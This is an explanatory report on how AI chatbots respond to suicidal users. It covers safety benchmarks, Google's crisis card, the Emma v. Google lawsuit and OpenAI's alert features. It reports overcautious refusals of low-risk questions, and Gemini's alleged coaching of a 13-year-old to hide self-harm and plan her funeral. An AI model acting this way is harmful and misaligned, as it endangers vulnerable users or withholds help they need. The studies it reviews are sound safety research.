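An August 2025 study led by Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research organization, has become the usual baseline. According to PsyPost, the researchers had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide on a five-point scale. They then put each question 100 times to each of three models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. They presumably collected the 9,000 responses through developer interfaces rather than the apps.

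McBain's team recorded whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini directly answered questions about suicide. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review of such studies. ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time, 404 Media reported. Gemini was reluctant to answer even low-risk questions. ConsumerAffairs described Gemini as the most inconsistent of the three in *AI chatbots inconsistent on suicide-related questions, study finds*.

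Refusing to discuss suicide is not always safe. If a mother asks which warning signs to look for in her son, who has just lost his job, a chatbot that refuses to answer fails her and perhaps her son. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which clinically inadequate refusals discouraged people from seeking help. A test that counts only dangerous answers would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refuses everything.

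The RAND study is limited because a direct answer can be bad and an indirect one can be kind and useful. Another 2025 study, by McBain and colleagues, tested the models' judgment with 24 scenarios from a standard test for counselors, in which the test-taker rates possible replies to a suicidal person. The score is the distance from expert ratings, so lower is better. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, about the same as untrained school staff, according to *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*. GPT-4o scored 45.7, close to counselors with a master's degree, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals. So Gemini's caution in the RAND study probably didn't come from better judgment about what to say to someone in danger.

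### Tests with single messages

Newer models do much better on single messages. Rosebud, which makes a journaling app, tested 28 models on five messages that expressed suicidal thoughts indirectly. *Introducing CARE* reports that only Gemini 3 passed all five. With so few messages, though, a model can pass them all partly by luck.

Stamatis and colleagues tried harder to get bad answers. They used ten prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and followed each with the excuse "This is for a presentation." Another language model judged the replies. Gemini 3 Flash gave a harmful one 8.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for DeepSeek V3 and 12.7% for Kimi K2, two Chinese models. On similar prompts about eating disorders, Gemini's rate was 40.1%. This gap suggests that developers have put most of their effort into suicide, where the lawsuits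 are. (The researchers' own chatbot, Ash, did better than all three.)

By September 2026, the leading chatbots no longer differed much in how they responded to a plain statement of suicidal thoughts. All the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested recommended help at the start, and nearly all of those recommendations named a specific service. The first replies varied more in whether they asked about the user's safety, with 72.6% doing so.

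### Tests with whole conversations

Liao and colleagues' test of Gemini is the most relevant because it covered the public chatbots after Google's announcement. Gemini detected the danger almost every time, but its replies were less reassuring.

GPT-5.4 read all the conversations and flagged nine kinds of harmful behavior, including validating harmful beliefs, playing down the danger, and taking the place of professional care or other people. Gemini 3.1 Pro received five or more flags in 35.8% of its 120 conversations, compared with 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. The rates were much higher for Grok 4.3, at 82.5%, and the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, at 77% to 93%.

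Gemini did worse with users who had suicidal thoughts but no plan (about 43%) than with those who had a plan (about 28%). This is consistent with Gemini responding more reliably to emergencies than to ordinary despair, though Liao and colleagues warn that the judge may also treat explicit messages differently.

With 120 conversations per chatbot, the difference between Gemini and its two rivals is too large to blame on chance, but it could still partly reflect the grading. A dismissive remark and a dangerous instruction each count as one flag, and one reply can collect several. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags, but they did so separately from the judge's labels. An OpenAI model was also grading an OpenAI product. Favoritism of that kind can't explain why Claude did better than Gemini, however, and Claude has also done well elsewhere. In 300 role plays designed by clinicians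 for the company Mpathic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). (AI labs pay Mpathic for advice.)

Which chatbot looks best depends a lot on the measure:

| Test | Measure | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, 2025 | Distance from expert ratings (lower is better) | 54.5 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 45.7 (GPT-4o) | 36.7 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
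| Liao and colleagues, public chatbots | Conversations with five or more harmful flags | 35.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 16.7% (GPT-5.5) | 10.0% (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| Nepal and colleagues, developer interface | Refusals, out of 10, after which it still recommended help | 9.94 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 8.17 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 0.01 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Results for the same chatbot can differ enough between tests that a company could truthfully advertise whichever it preferred. Claude had the fewest harmful conversations in one test but stopped making referrals soonest in another. The second result is mixed, because the four Claude models that Nepal and colleagues tested kept asking about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help.

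Rein and colleagues, of the data company Scale AI, tried to score several parts of a good reply at once. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 short conversations. Each conversation has its own weighted list of roughly ten things the reply should do or avoid. A reply that meets items worth 90 of 120 points, for example, scores 75%. The researchers ran 25 models through a developer interface and used a majority vote of three other language models to grade the replies.

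Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%, and the median was 71.4%. Muse models also came second and third, and no model from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic scored above the third-place score of 80.6%. Replies that clinicians had revised scored 98.7%, a generous upper limit because the same clinicians had edited the scoring lists.

The models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the items about harmful content but only 46.0% of those about calming the situation. Even when a model met every item about recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one item about getting help in 35.3% of conversations. Most of those conversations did mention some human help, but in 18% of them the final reply mentioned none, and in 5.5% the model never mentioned any.

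Google's hotline card could be quite useful here. The gap between 18% and 5.5% comes from conversations in which the model mentioned help early on but not in its last reply. If Google's system detected the crisis, a card that stays on the screen would cover both these conversations and the 5.5%. It wouldn't supply the missing 54% of calming behavior.

Rein and colleagues also published 20 longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which people tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fail. They found at least one violation in 18 of them. The most common was sycophancy, followed by encouraging emotional dependency and reinforcing psychosis. They didn't test other models this way, so the result doesn't show that Gemini is worse than its competitors, but it is another sign that passing short tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave in long conversations.

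In the largest study, published on August 31, 2026, the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model versions. Automated judges assessed the models on 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This improvement is directly relevant to the case of Jonathan Gavalas, who was using Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Transluce could test the older models only outside the apps in which people had used them.

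The remaining failures are harder to catch by simply counting bad replies. A model may urge someone to seek support and then help with a farewell note in the same reply, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). Older models were more likely to give harmful help with no warning. This is progress, but a grader who only checks for a hotline number would pass the mixed reply as well as a good one. Asked about the findings, Jones Bell told Axios that "Gemini continues to improve".

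### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all of these results depend on invented users, who may be too easy or too hard to help. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with answers from an American health survey. When Gemini models received only a level of severity and had to play a patient, 75% to 97.5% of the patients had suicidal thoughts. When models received a detailed profile of symptoms instead, the share was 31% to 36%. Among the 10,760 real respondents with at least mild symptoms of depression, it was 14.3%. (The real group was probably less ill on average, which would account for some of the difference.)

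A language model asked to play a depressed person tends to play a textbook case. Real people are more varied, and many of them mention suicide vaguely, joke about it or stop replying. If chatbots learn to handle the textbook case, their scores will rise faster than their performance with real users. Clinicians can write more realistic messages, as they did for Rein and colleagues, but they write them in advance, so the messages can't be based on the chatbot's latest reply.

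Transluce dealt with this partly by modeling its simulated users on anonymized chat patterns from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google instead gave Transluce access so it could compare the Gemini app with Gemini's developer interface. The simulated users therefore probably resemble ChatGPT and Claude users more than Gemini users.

Researchers like to test chatbots through the developer interface because they can run thousands of conversations automatically, but it gives them the bare model, without the app's hidden instructions or panels. Transluce found that the apps were generally no safer than the developer interface, "other than resource banners". So tests through the developer interface, such as those by Nepal and Rein, are probably a fair guide to Gemini's replies, but they can't assess the hotline card, the main feature Google added in April.

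The scores also go out of date quickly. The tests published in 2026 cover Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash Lite and 3.7 Flash, and users generally can't tell how much a result for one model applies to the next. A newer version can also score lower than the one before it. In the test by Rein and colleagues, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9%, 3.5 points below the previous version.

A more basic problem is that the graders in these tests never saw whether anyone got better or worse. Clinicians are surely right on many points about what makes a good reply, but they also disagree with each other. Nobody has tested whether Gemini's ten referrals in a row would eventually persuade someone to seek help or drive them away.

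### How to measure the April features

No published study appears to have measured how the April features affect users. Transluce's finding about banners comes closest, but its users were simulated, so it can't show whether a hotline helps people. Liao and colleagues tested Gemini while the card was available, but they graded Gemini's replies, not the card's effect on users.

Anyone with a few phones could start by auditing when the card appears. Testers would act out crisis conversations in the Gemini app, along with harmless ones that sound similar, such as a novelist's questions or a widow's grief. They would record whether the card, the "Help is available" module or nothing appeared, after how many messages, and whether it stayed. They should repeat the test by voice, in several languages and in AI Mode. The health chatbot that Moen described usually failed to show its crisis banner,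 so Google's card may not always work either.

With 300 crisis conversations, auditors could estimate the share that trigger the card to within about six percentage points. False alarms should be rare, so measuring their rate would take more conversations. If none of 3,000 harmless conversations triggered the card, the auditors could be about 95% confident that the false alarm rate for similar conversations was below 0.1%.

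Researchers would need Google's cooperation to find out whether the card helps. Google could randomly assign users to different versions of the card, since withholding it from half of the people in crisis would be hard to defend. It could compare the plain card with one that includes a question about what is stopping the person from making contact, as Koko's bot asked. Before April, it could have compared the new card with the old panel.

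The main outcome should be a conversation with a counselor, since a tap may lead only to a web page or a queue. Hotlines could count contacts from a link used only by Gemini, without identifying anyone. Google could also invite users to take a short survey a day or a week later on whether they felt safer and whether the card had discouraged them from confiding in the chatbot. The analysis would have to include everyone assigned to each version, not just those who tapped or replied, because people who respond are probably doing better than those who don't.

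Such a trial wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose 16% of people who see the plain card contact a hotline, which is the more cautious figure from Koko's control group. The researchers would need about 1,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 21,600 in each to detect an increase to 17%. If 1.5 million Gemini users a month are in a suicidal crisis, as OpenAI's rate would imply, enough people for even the larger trial would see the card within a day or so.

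Deaths would be far harder to study. If one in 1,000 of these people died by suicide within a year and a better card prevented a tenth of those deaths (both made-up numbers), the trial would need about 1.5 million people in each group. The researchers would also have to match Gemini accounts to death records, which many users would reasonably object to. Counting contacts with a counselor is an imperfect substitute for counting deaths, but there is some evidence that these contacts help.

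Even without a trial, Google could publish useful monthly data for each country: how often each panel appeared, how many people tapped each option or dismissed the card, and how many reached a counselor. Clinicians could read a random sample of conversations from consenting users, including conversations where no card appeared, to estimate false alarms and missed crises. Google would also need to publish the dates when it changed the model or the detection threshold. Otherwise, a rise in the share of people tapping the card could mean only that Google had started showing it to fewer people who didn't need it.

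## Protections for minors and the case of a school account

In the last part of Google's April post, Jones Bell and Richardson give three examples of "existing" protections for users under 18. Gemini has guardrails against acting as a companion, including by claiming to be human or to have human attributes. It should avoid language that "simulates intimacy or expresses needs", so that children don't come to depend on it emotionally. It should also not encourage bullying or other harassment.

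If a 14-year-old writes that she has to go to bed, for instance, Gemini could wish her good night but shouldn't tell her it will miss her. None of the three examples is about suicide. The two executives mention avoiding "harmful topics" but describe no separate crisis response for minors, so a suicidal 14-year-old presumably gets the same hotline card as an adult.

The persona rules seem to work for the youngest users. Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* found that the under-13 version clearly told children it was a computer and not a friend, and refused to role-play. It still gave emotional support and mental health advice, which the organization thinks no chatbot should give to anyone under 18. More seriously, it forgot earlier messages in the same chat. After some testers had talked about hurting themselves, it gave them information that could have helped them do it.

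Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated Gemini's versions for children and teenagers "High Risk". Both appeared to be the adult chatbot with extra filters, and both failed to recognize serious mental health symptoms.

### Ages, accounts and parental controls

Google's post doesn't explain how the company decides that a user is a minor. The most obvious evidence is the account. Parents can give a child under 13 access to Gemini through a supervised account in Family Link, Google's parental control app. Teenagers from 13 to 17 can manage their own accounts or agree to parental controls. A 14-year-old using her father's account would presumably look like an adult, unless Google inferred her age from her activity.

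Google's AI may not use a child's age even when the company knows it. In the 2025 tests, Gemini gave 5-year-olds and 12-year-olds the same answers, although their supervised accounts showed their ages.

Parents and schools can turn off the Gemini app through Family Link or Google's administrator console. They have had much less control over the AI in Google Search, which includes AI Mode and AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results. When Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) came out in July, an adult could block google.com, but no setting allowed a child to search without the AI features. In May, Google had made AI Mode easier to reach by adding an "Ask Anything" box below every AI Overview.

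### Emma v. Google

In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued Google over conversations she had with AI Mode on a school laptop. The complaint calls her Emma. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT but not Google Search, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), so she could still use a chatbot through Search.

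The family's lawyers give their account in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). AI Mode allegedly appeared when Emma did an ordinary search. She began using it heavily in December 2025, and by March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, late into the night. She once asked it, "how do i stop my addiction of asking ai random questions". Her parents didn't know she had access to it.

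The complaint alleges that Gemini, the model behind AI Mode, convinced Emma that she had several serious psychological disorders. Gemini allegedly gave her information when she asked about ways to end her life, coached her on hiding her distress and self-harm from her family and friends, and helped her plan her funeral, including the songs.

On February 13, Emma started a Google document titled "Funeral". The school's third-party monitoring software did not flag it until March 17, according to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026). By the lawyers' account, the software was misconfigured and still sent its alerts to a counselor who had left the school nine months earlier. The former counselor warned Emma's parents. Her mother, who was away from home, logged in to Emma's school account and watched her write a suicide note until her father intervened.

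Emma survived. Her parents took her for an emergency psychiatric evaluation, and she now has therapy every week, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026).

These are the family's allegations, and the full chat records aren't public. The complaint describes Emma as a happy, straight-A student with no history of mental illness, which suggests the chatbot caused her crisis but doesn't prove it. Depression often begins in adolescence, and a girl who was becoming depressed might well have talked to a chatbot more. Still, if Gemini coached a suicidal 13-year-old to hide her condition from her parents, that would be a very bad failure whatever caused the condition.

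Google's listed protections for minors would probably have done little about this, even if they had applied to AI Mode. In the published accounts of the complaint, Gemini diagnoses Emma, answers her questions and helps her keep a secret, but it doesn't pose as a human or declare its love for her. The rule against emotional dependence comes closest to her situation, but Google describes it in terms of intimate or needy language, and a child can become dependent on a chatbot that uses neither.

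### The claims, the date and the court

The parents bring eight claims against Google and Alphabet, according to Bot Mutiny. Two allege strict product liability, for defective design and failure to warn. Three allege negligence, and the other three allege fraudulent concealment, negligent infliction of emotional distress, and violation of California's companion chatbot law.

A Google spokesperson, Jose Castaneda, told AFP that the company was reviewing the claims and took them "very seriously". Google also says that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass those safeguards. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, replied that Emma "was able to keep going back over and over and over again".

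Sources disagree about when and where the parents sued. The EdTech Law Center gives the date as November 4, but AFP and the New York Times reported that the parents filed on Monday, which was November 2. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Bot Mutiny, which cites the complaint, also gives November 2, and the lawyers announced the suit on November 4. Bot Mutiny lists the case as 26CV507724 in Santa Clara County Superior Court.

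Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a defendant removed (transferred) the case from state court to federal court in California on Wednesday, November 4. The complaint's file name on the lawyers' website supports this, because it contains that date and "Dkt-001-1", which looks like a federal court's number for an attachment to the first entry in a case. So the parents sued in state court on November 2, two days before the removal. They can ask the federal judge to send the case back. No court had ruled on any of the allegations by November 6, and there has been no sign of a ruling since.

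### Which products have the crisis features

Emma's crisis came three weeks before Google announced the hotline card, so her case isn't evidence about how well the card works. A student in her position might not see the card today, since the April post mentions only "Gemini" and not AI Mode, AI Overview or school accounts. Google would have to build the card into Search separately.

| Product and account | In the April post? | Crisis help | Could a parent or school turn it off in mid-2026? |
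|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, minor's personal account | Yes, with no exception for minors | Presumably the hotline card and the "Help is available" module | Yes, through Family Link |
| Gemini app, school account | Not mentioned | Not specified | Yes, through the administrator's console |
| AI Mode | Not mentioned | Referrals in its replies, and sometimes Search's own crisis box | Only by blocking Search |
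| AI Overview | Not mentioned | The same, but less often | Only by blocking Search |

The post doesn't provide for alerting a parent, a school or anyone else in any of these cases. According to the complaint, Google's products never issued "an alert of any kind" in Emma's case. ChatGPT can already alert parents, and Google seems to be building a similar feature for Gemini, but an alert tied to the Gemini app wouldn't help a child using AI Mode.

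Parents may also find it harder to check a student's chats themselves. People with ordinary Google accounts can read complete transcripts of their chats, but the complaint alleges that Google suppresses these records for student accounts, so neither schools nor parents can see them. If so, Emma's mother could watch Emma write a note in Google Docs but could not have read the months of conversation before it.

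If Google sent alerts to schools, it would depend on the same kind of contact list that was out of date at Emma's school, and someone would have to read the alerts in the evenings and during vacations.

### How AI Mode responds to children in crisis

The best outside evidence on AI Mode is in Common Sense Media's *Google Search*. Between May 19 and July 1, 2026, testers tried AI Mode and AI Overview with accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. For each feature, they identified 214 prompts that clearly called for a hotline or a medical referral, on subjects including suicide, psychosis, eating disorders and drugs. AI Mode gave the appropriate referral 77% of the time and AI Overview 58%.

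AI Mode did much better on suicide. It gave a referral in 96% of cases involving suicidal thoughts, above the organization's minimum of 95%. AI Overview responded properly to 71% of explicit statements and about half of the indirect ones. The AI Mode result gives some support to Google's argument that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm. But the testers used single prompts and short sequences, while Emma allegedly exchanged thousands of messages. The tests also came after her crisis, so AI Mode may have improved by then.

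A proper hotline card would help with some of the failures. When a tester wrote "I feel like I am a burden to my family", AI Mode gave no reply, only a list of links, including some to forums where people discuss suicidal thoughts. Both features also sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that has been disconnected since 2023. A prewritten card would avoid that mistake, provided somebody keeps it up to date.

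The testers found no meaningful difference between the 11-year-old's results and the 15-year-old's. In the alcohol and drug section of the test, neither feature showed any sign of detecting that the user was a minor. AI Overview treated one child who reported arriving in class "still buzzed" as a college student. The features suggested talking to a trusted adult in only 2 of 60 searches on the subject.

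Common Sense Media gave the AI features in Search its lowest rating, "Unacceptable Risk". It doesn't penalize false alarms because it considers it harmless to offer crisis resources to someone who doesn't need them. The two reviews it cites support this only indirectly, since they are about asking people about suicide rather than offering them resources.

Google objected that the prompts didn't reflect typical use and that it couldn't reproduce many of the results, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026). The first objection has some force, since the testers wrote the prompts themselves. The second is weaker, because inconsistency was one of the findings: the same disclosure might bring up a hotline, a list of links or nothing. Google also told the testers that it had made changes to address some of the prompts, which they hadn't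 verified. (The institute that ran the tests takes money from AI companies, including some whose products it rates.)

### The KORA results

The complaint relies on different tests to argue that Google released a dangerous model. KORA, a nonprofit research initiative, measures how safely AI models respond to children. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint cites KORA's finding that Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025, scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor and handled teenagers' mental health appropriately only 7% of the time.

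KORA's own summary, Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, supports the general claim, reporting that Gemini 3 models did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. It doesn't include the 33% or 7% figures, but it gives an average mental health score of 28% across all 32 models. If the 7% is right, Gemini 3 Flash scored about a quarter of that average, which was already low. Anthropic's models had a median overall score of 75% and OpenAI's 55%, with Google's further behind.

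The lawyers also write that Gemini 3 Flash received failing marks on "dozens of metrics" related to youth mental health. KORA has 25 risk categories, most of them unrelated to mental health, so the metrics are presumably individual test scenarios.

Even if every number is right, the results can't prove the complaint's allegation that Google's leaders knew the model was dangerous when they released it. Herlin's summary cites a survey from February 2026, so KORA published the summary at least two months after the release. To prove what Sundar Pichai or Google's co-founder Sergey Brin knew in December, the parents would need Google's internal tests or messages. The benchmark also evaluates the models themselves, whereas Emma was using one inside a search product, with whatever instructions and filters Google had added.

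KORA ran each test twice, once normally and once after telling the model that it was talking to a child of a particular age. Every model improved when told the age, by 26 points on average. The gain for psychological and emotional safety was smaller, at 14 points, but still large for one added sentence. Google could easily add that sentence whenever a child's account shows an age.

KORA also checked which behaviors went along with a high overall score. Suggesting that the child involve a parent, teacher or other trusted adult had the strongest link, accounting for 77% of the variation between models. Avoiding human-like behavior, the main subject of Google's listed protections, accounted for about 1%. The persona rules can still be useful, because the overall score covers everything from homework to online safety and may barely reflect the harm a romantic chatbot can do. The link with trusted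 adults may be partly circular if KORA's graders gave credit for mentioning one. Still, a model that keeps sending children back to adults would be doing nearly the opposite of what Emma's parents describe.

In July, KORA also tested finished apps. In *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, an AI playing a child held 1,144 conversations with 11 apps, and another AI graded them. The grader failed 47% of the conversations, and no app earned an A. This time, refusing to flatter the child was the best predictor of safety and pointing to a trusted adult was a weaker one, so it isn't settled which habits best predict safety. The apps' settings and policies also looked safer than their conversations, which is a good reason not to judge Gemini by Google's list of protections. KORA acknowledges that its simulated child may not talk like a real one and that its short conversations miss effects that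 build up over weeks.

### What schools can turn off

In July, Common Sense Media (2026) recommended that Google turn off AI search features by default for minors. Google announced a different change in November, the same week that Emma's parents sued. *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the company will turn off its AI tools for school students next year unless administrators turn them on, but that a school that refuses the tools will also lose Google Search. The change will start in the United States and then extend worldwide, and Google hadn't set a date for it, according to *Google To Turn Off its AI Tools For School Children By Default* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

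Schools that want Google Search will be able to choose between its existing AI features and a new one meant for schoolwork. They won't be able to choose Search without AI; a Google executive told the New York Times that the two are "deeply integrated". For a school like Emma's, which had tried to keep chatbots out, the plan would close the gap only if the school gave up Search or the schoolwork tool responded to a suicidal student better than AI Mode allegedly did.

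The Los Angeles school district has already gone further by disabling AI Mode on students' devices at the start of the school year and AI Overview in November, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). This seems to conflict with the claim that schools can't separate Search from its AI. The district may have found a technical workaround that smaller districts lack the staff to copy, and it's unclear whether the workaround would still work under Google's new policy.

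On December 1, parents from eight states filed a class action in federal court in Texas, asking for an order to remove Gemini from Google's education products. They aren't seeking damages. The EdTech Law Center, which represents Emma, is one of the firms behind the suit, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). Google responded that it gives schools "control over the technology in their classrooms". Emma's school had that control over the Gemini app and used it.

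## How ChatGPT's safeguards differ from Gemini's

ChatGPT can alert a teenager's parents or a person whom an adult user has chosen. Google has announced no feature that would have alerted Emma's parents directly. They learned that she was in danger from a counselor who no longer worked at her school. OpenAI has also published figures on how its model replies to suicidal users, which Google hasn't done for Gemini.

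### OpenAI's changes in 2025

In August 2025, ChatGPT responded to suicidal users mainly by referring them to help in the reply itself. OpenAI had trained its models to direct people to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an international directory of helplines elsewhere. A classifier also blocked replies that broke the safety rules, though OpenAI admitted that the classifier sometimes missed violations because it rated them as less serious than they were.

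The following week, after the parents of a 16-year-old had sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company announced its plans for the next 120 days in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). Under one plan, ChatGPT would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, even if the user had picked a different model. Reasoning models work through a problem before replying, and OpenAI had found in tests that they follow safety guidelines more consistently. ChatGPT's recently added router, software that chooses between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, would make the switch.

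Routing could improve the replies, which a hotline card can't do. But it works only if the system detects the distress, and a reasoning model can still reply badly, as Grok 4.1 Fast did with delusional users.

OpenAI launched parental controls on September 29, 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. If it finds any, a small team of trained staff reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company accepted that some alerts would be false alarms but argued that this was better than not alerting parents.

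OpenAI weighs privacy differently for teenagers and adults. *Building towards age prediction* (2025) puts teenagers' safety "ahead of privacy and freedom". For users in general, OpenAI wrote in August that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private, though it may refer imminent threats to other people. In September it was still working out when to call emergency services if a teenager's life was in danger and no parent could be reached. Its current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, doesn't mention such calls.

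ChatGPT alerts parents only if their teenager agrees to link accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* predicted that persuading teenagers to do this would be hard. A teenager can also unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts, although ChatGPT tells the parent about the unlinking. OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), but gave no numbers.

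### What the 91% figure means

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI later estimated that, compared with the August 15 version, the new version gave 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% fewer in conversations where users seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

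These estimates come from real use, but OpenAI didn't publish the rates behind them. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people a week who may be planning suicide received one important reply, 42,000 of them would get a bad one at a rate of 3.5%, and 4,200 at 0.35%.

The best-known figure comes from a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which the new model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies and used software to grade the results. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes OpenAI's tests of this kind as typically very long conversations in which an earlier model had already behaved badly.

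The test conversations were harder than most, so the 91% score doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users. Its failure rate in ordinary conversations is probably much lower. But the test was designed for long and dangerous conversations, and one failure in eleven is a lot for users in that situation. The test graded only replies, so the score doesn't measure how many people were safer afterward. It also depends on OpenAI's view of a good reply, which its own clinicians often disagreed about.

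The choice of conversations may also have inflated the new model's score. OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model that was no better overall could still score higher because it fails on different cases.

Two other results support a smaller improvement. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult suicide and self-harm conversations found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older and weaker baseline than the August version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two self-harm tests, which another language model graded. The share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for conversations about a user's intent to self-harm, and from 80.5% to 89.0% for those about self-harm instructions. Failures fell by a little under half in both, compared with about 60% in the test that produced the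 91% figure. Both tests also set a low bar, because a reply passed if it contained nothing that OpenAI prohibits, whether or not it helped.

The improvement only partly carried over to the next model. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on delusions and emotional dependence, though better than the August one. Early measurements from real use showed no clear change on suicide. By May 2026 the default model was GPT-5.5 Instant, so the 91% figure applies to a model most users no longer use. Still, OpenAI published numbers that outsiders can challenge, including a result that made its new model look worse, while Google has published nothing comparable.

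### How Trusted Contact works

When Google announced its hotline card on April 7, 2026, ChatGPT could alert the parents of teenagers with linked accounts, but it could not alert anyone about an adult user. OpenAI added alerts about adult users on May 7 (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

Suppose an adult user named Daniel wants his sister Ruth to know if he is ever in danger. ChatGPT's settings let him name one adult, so he enters Ruth's email address and, ideally, her phone number. Ruth doesn't need a ChatGPT account. She receives an invitation that explains the role and has one week to accept. The feature stays inactive until she does. If she declines or doesn't respond, ChatGPT notifies Daniel so that he can choose someone else.

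Some months later, OpenAI's monitoring software flags something Daniel writes about suicide as a serious concern. ChatGPT tells him that it may notify Ruth, encourages him to contact her himself, and suggests ways to start the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human reviewers only if the user has received the notice about the trusted contact, so Daniel knows that a stranger may read what he wrote.

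Trained staff then review the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour but doesn't promise it. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends Ruth a short message by email, text or WhatsApp, or in the app. The message says that Daniel discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks her to check in with him, but it doesn't include any of the conversation.

The message also links to *Being someone's trusted contact*, in which OpenAI recommends asking plainly whether the person is thinking about suicide, listening, and offering to call a helpline together. If Ruth can't reach Daniel, she can try someone else who might be able to check on him, and she should call emergency services if he may be in immediate danger. OpenAI tells contacts that they aren't responsible for the person's safety, though a sister may still feel responsible.

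The notice to Daniel may be the most useful step. It gives him a reason to call Ruth before anyone else does, and it makes the alert less of a betrayal. It also gives him a chance to remove her as his contact, which he can do at any time. OpenAI doesn't explain whether removing her would stop an alert already under review.

OpenAI may have narrowed what triggers an alert since the launch. The May announcement mentions self-harm, but the help page mentions only suicide. If the help page reflects the actual rule, a user who self-harms without wanting to die might no longer trigger an alert. Alerts to parents still cover self-harm.

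### Where Trusted Contact can fail

Trusted Contact is most likely to fail because the user never enrolled. Rhitu Chatterjee, who reported NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), and her editor had both used ChatGPT, but it had never told them about the feature. A colleague created a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked about the feature aloud, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no figures.

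OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest Trusted Contact when someone types about suicidal thoughts. That could be too late, because the contact still has to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency. OpenAI could easily do this when people create an account, much as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact.

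Even a well-advertised alert feature would miss some of the people who need it most. Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29, had told ChatGPT, but not her parents, therapist or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). An alert might have informed her parents, but she would have had to name someone in advance, and her silence suggests that she might not have. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, and she doubted that a chatbot could get them past that belief.

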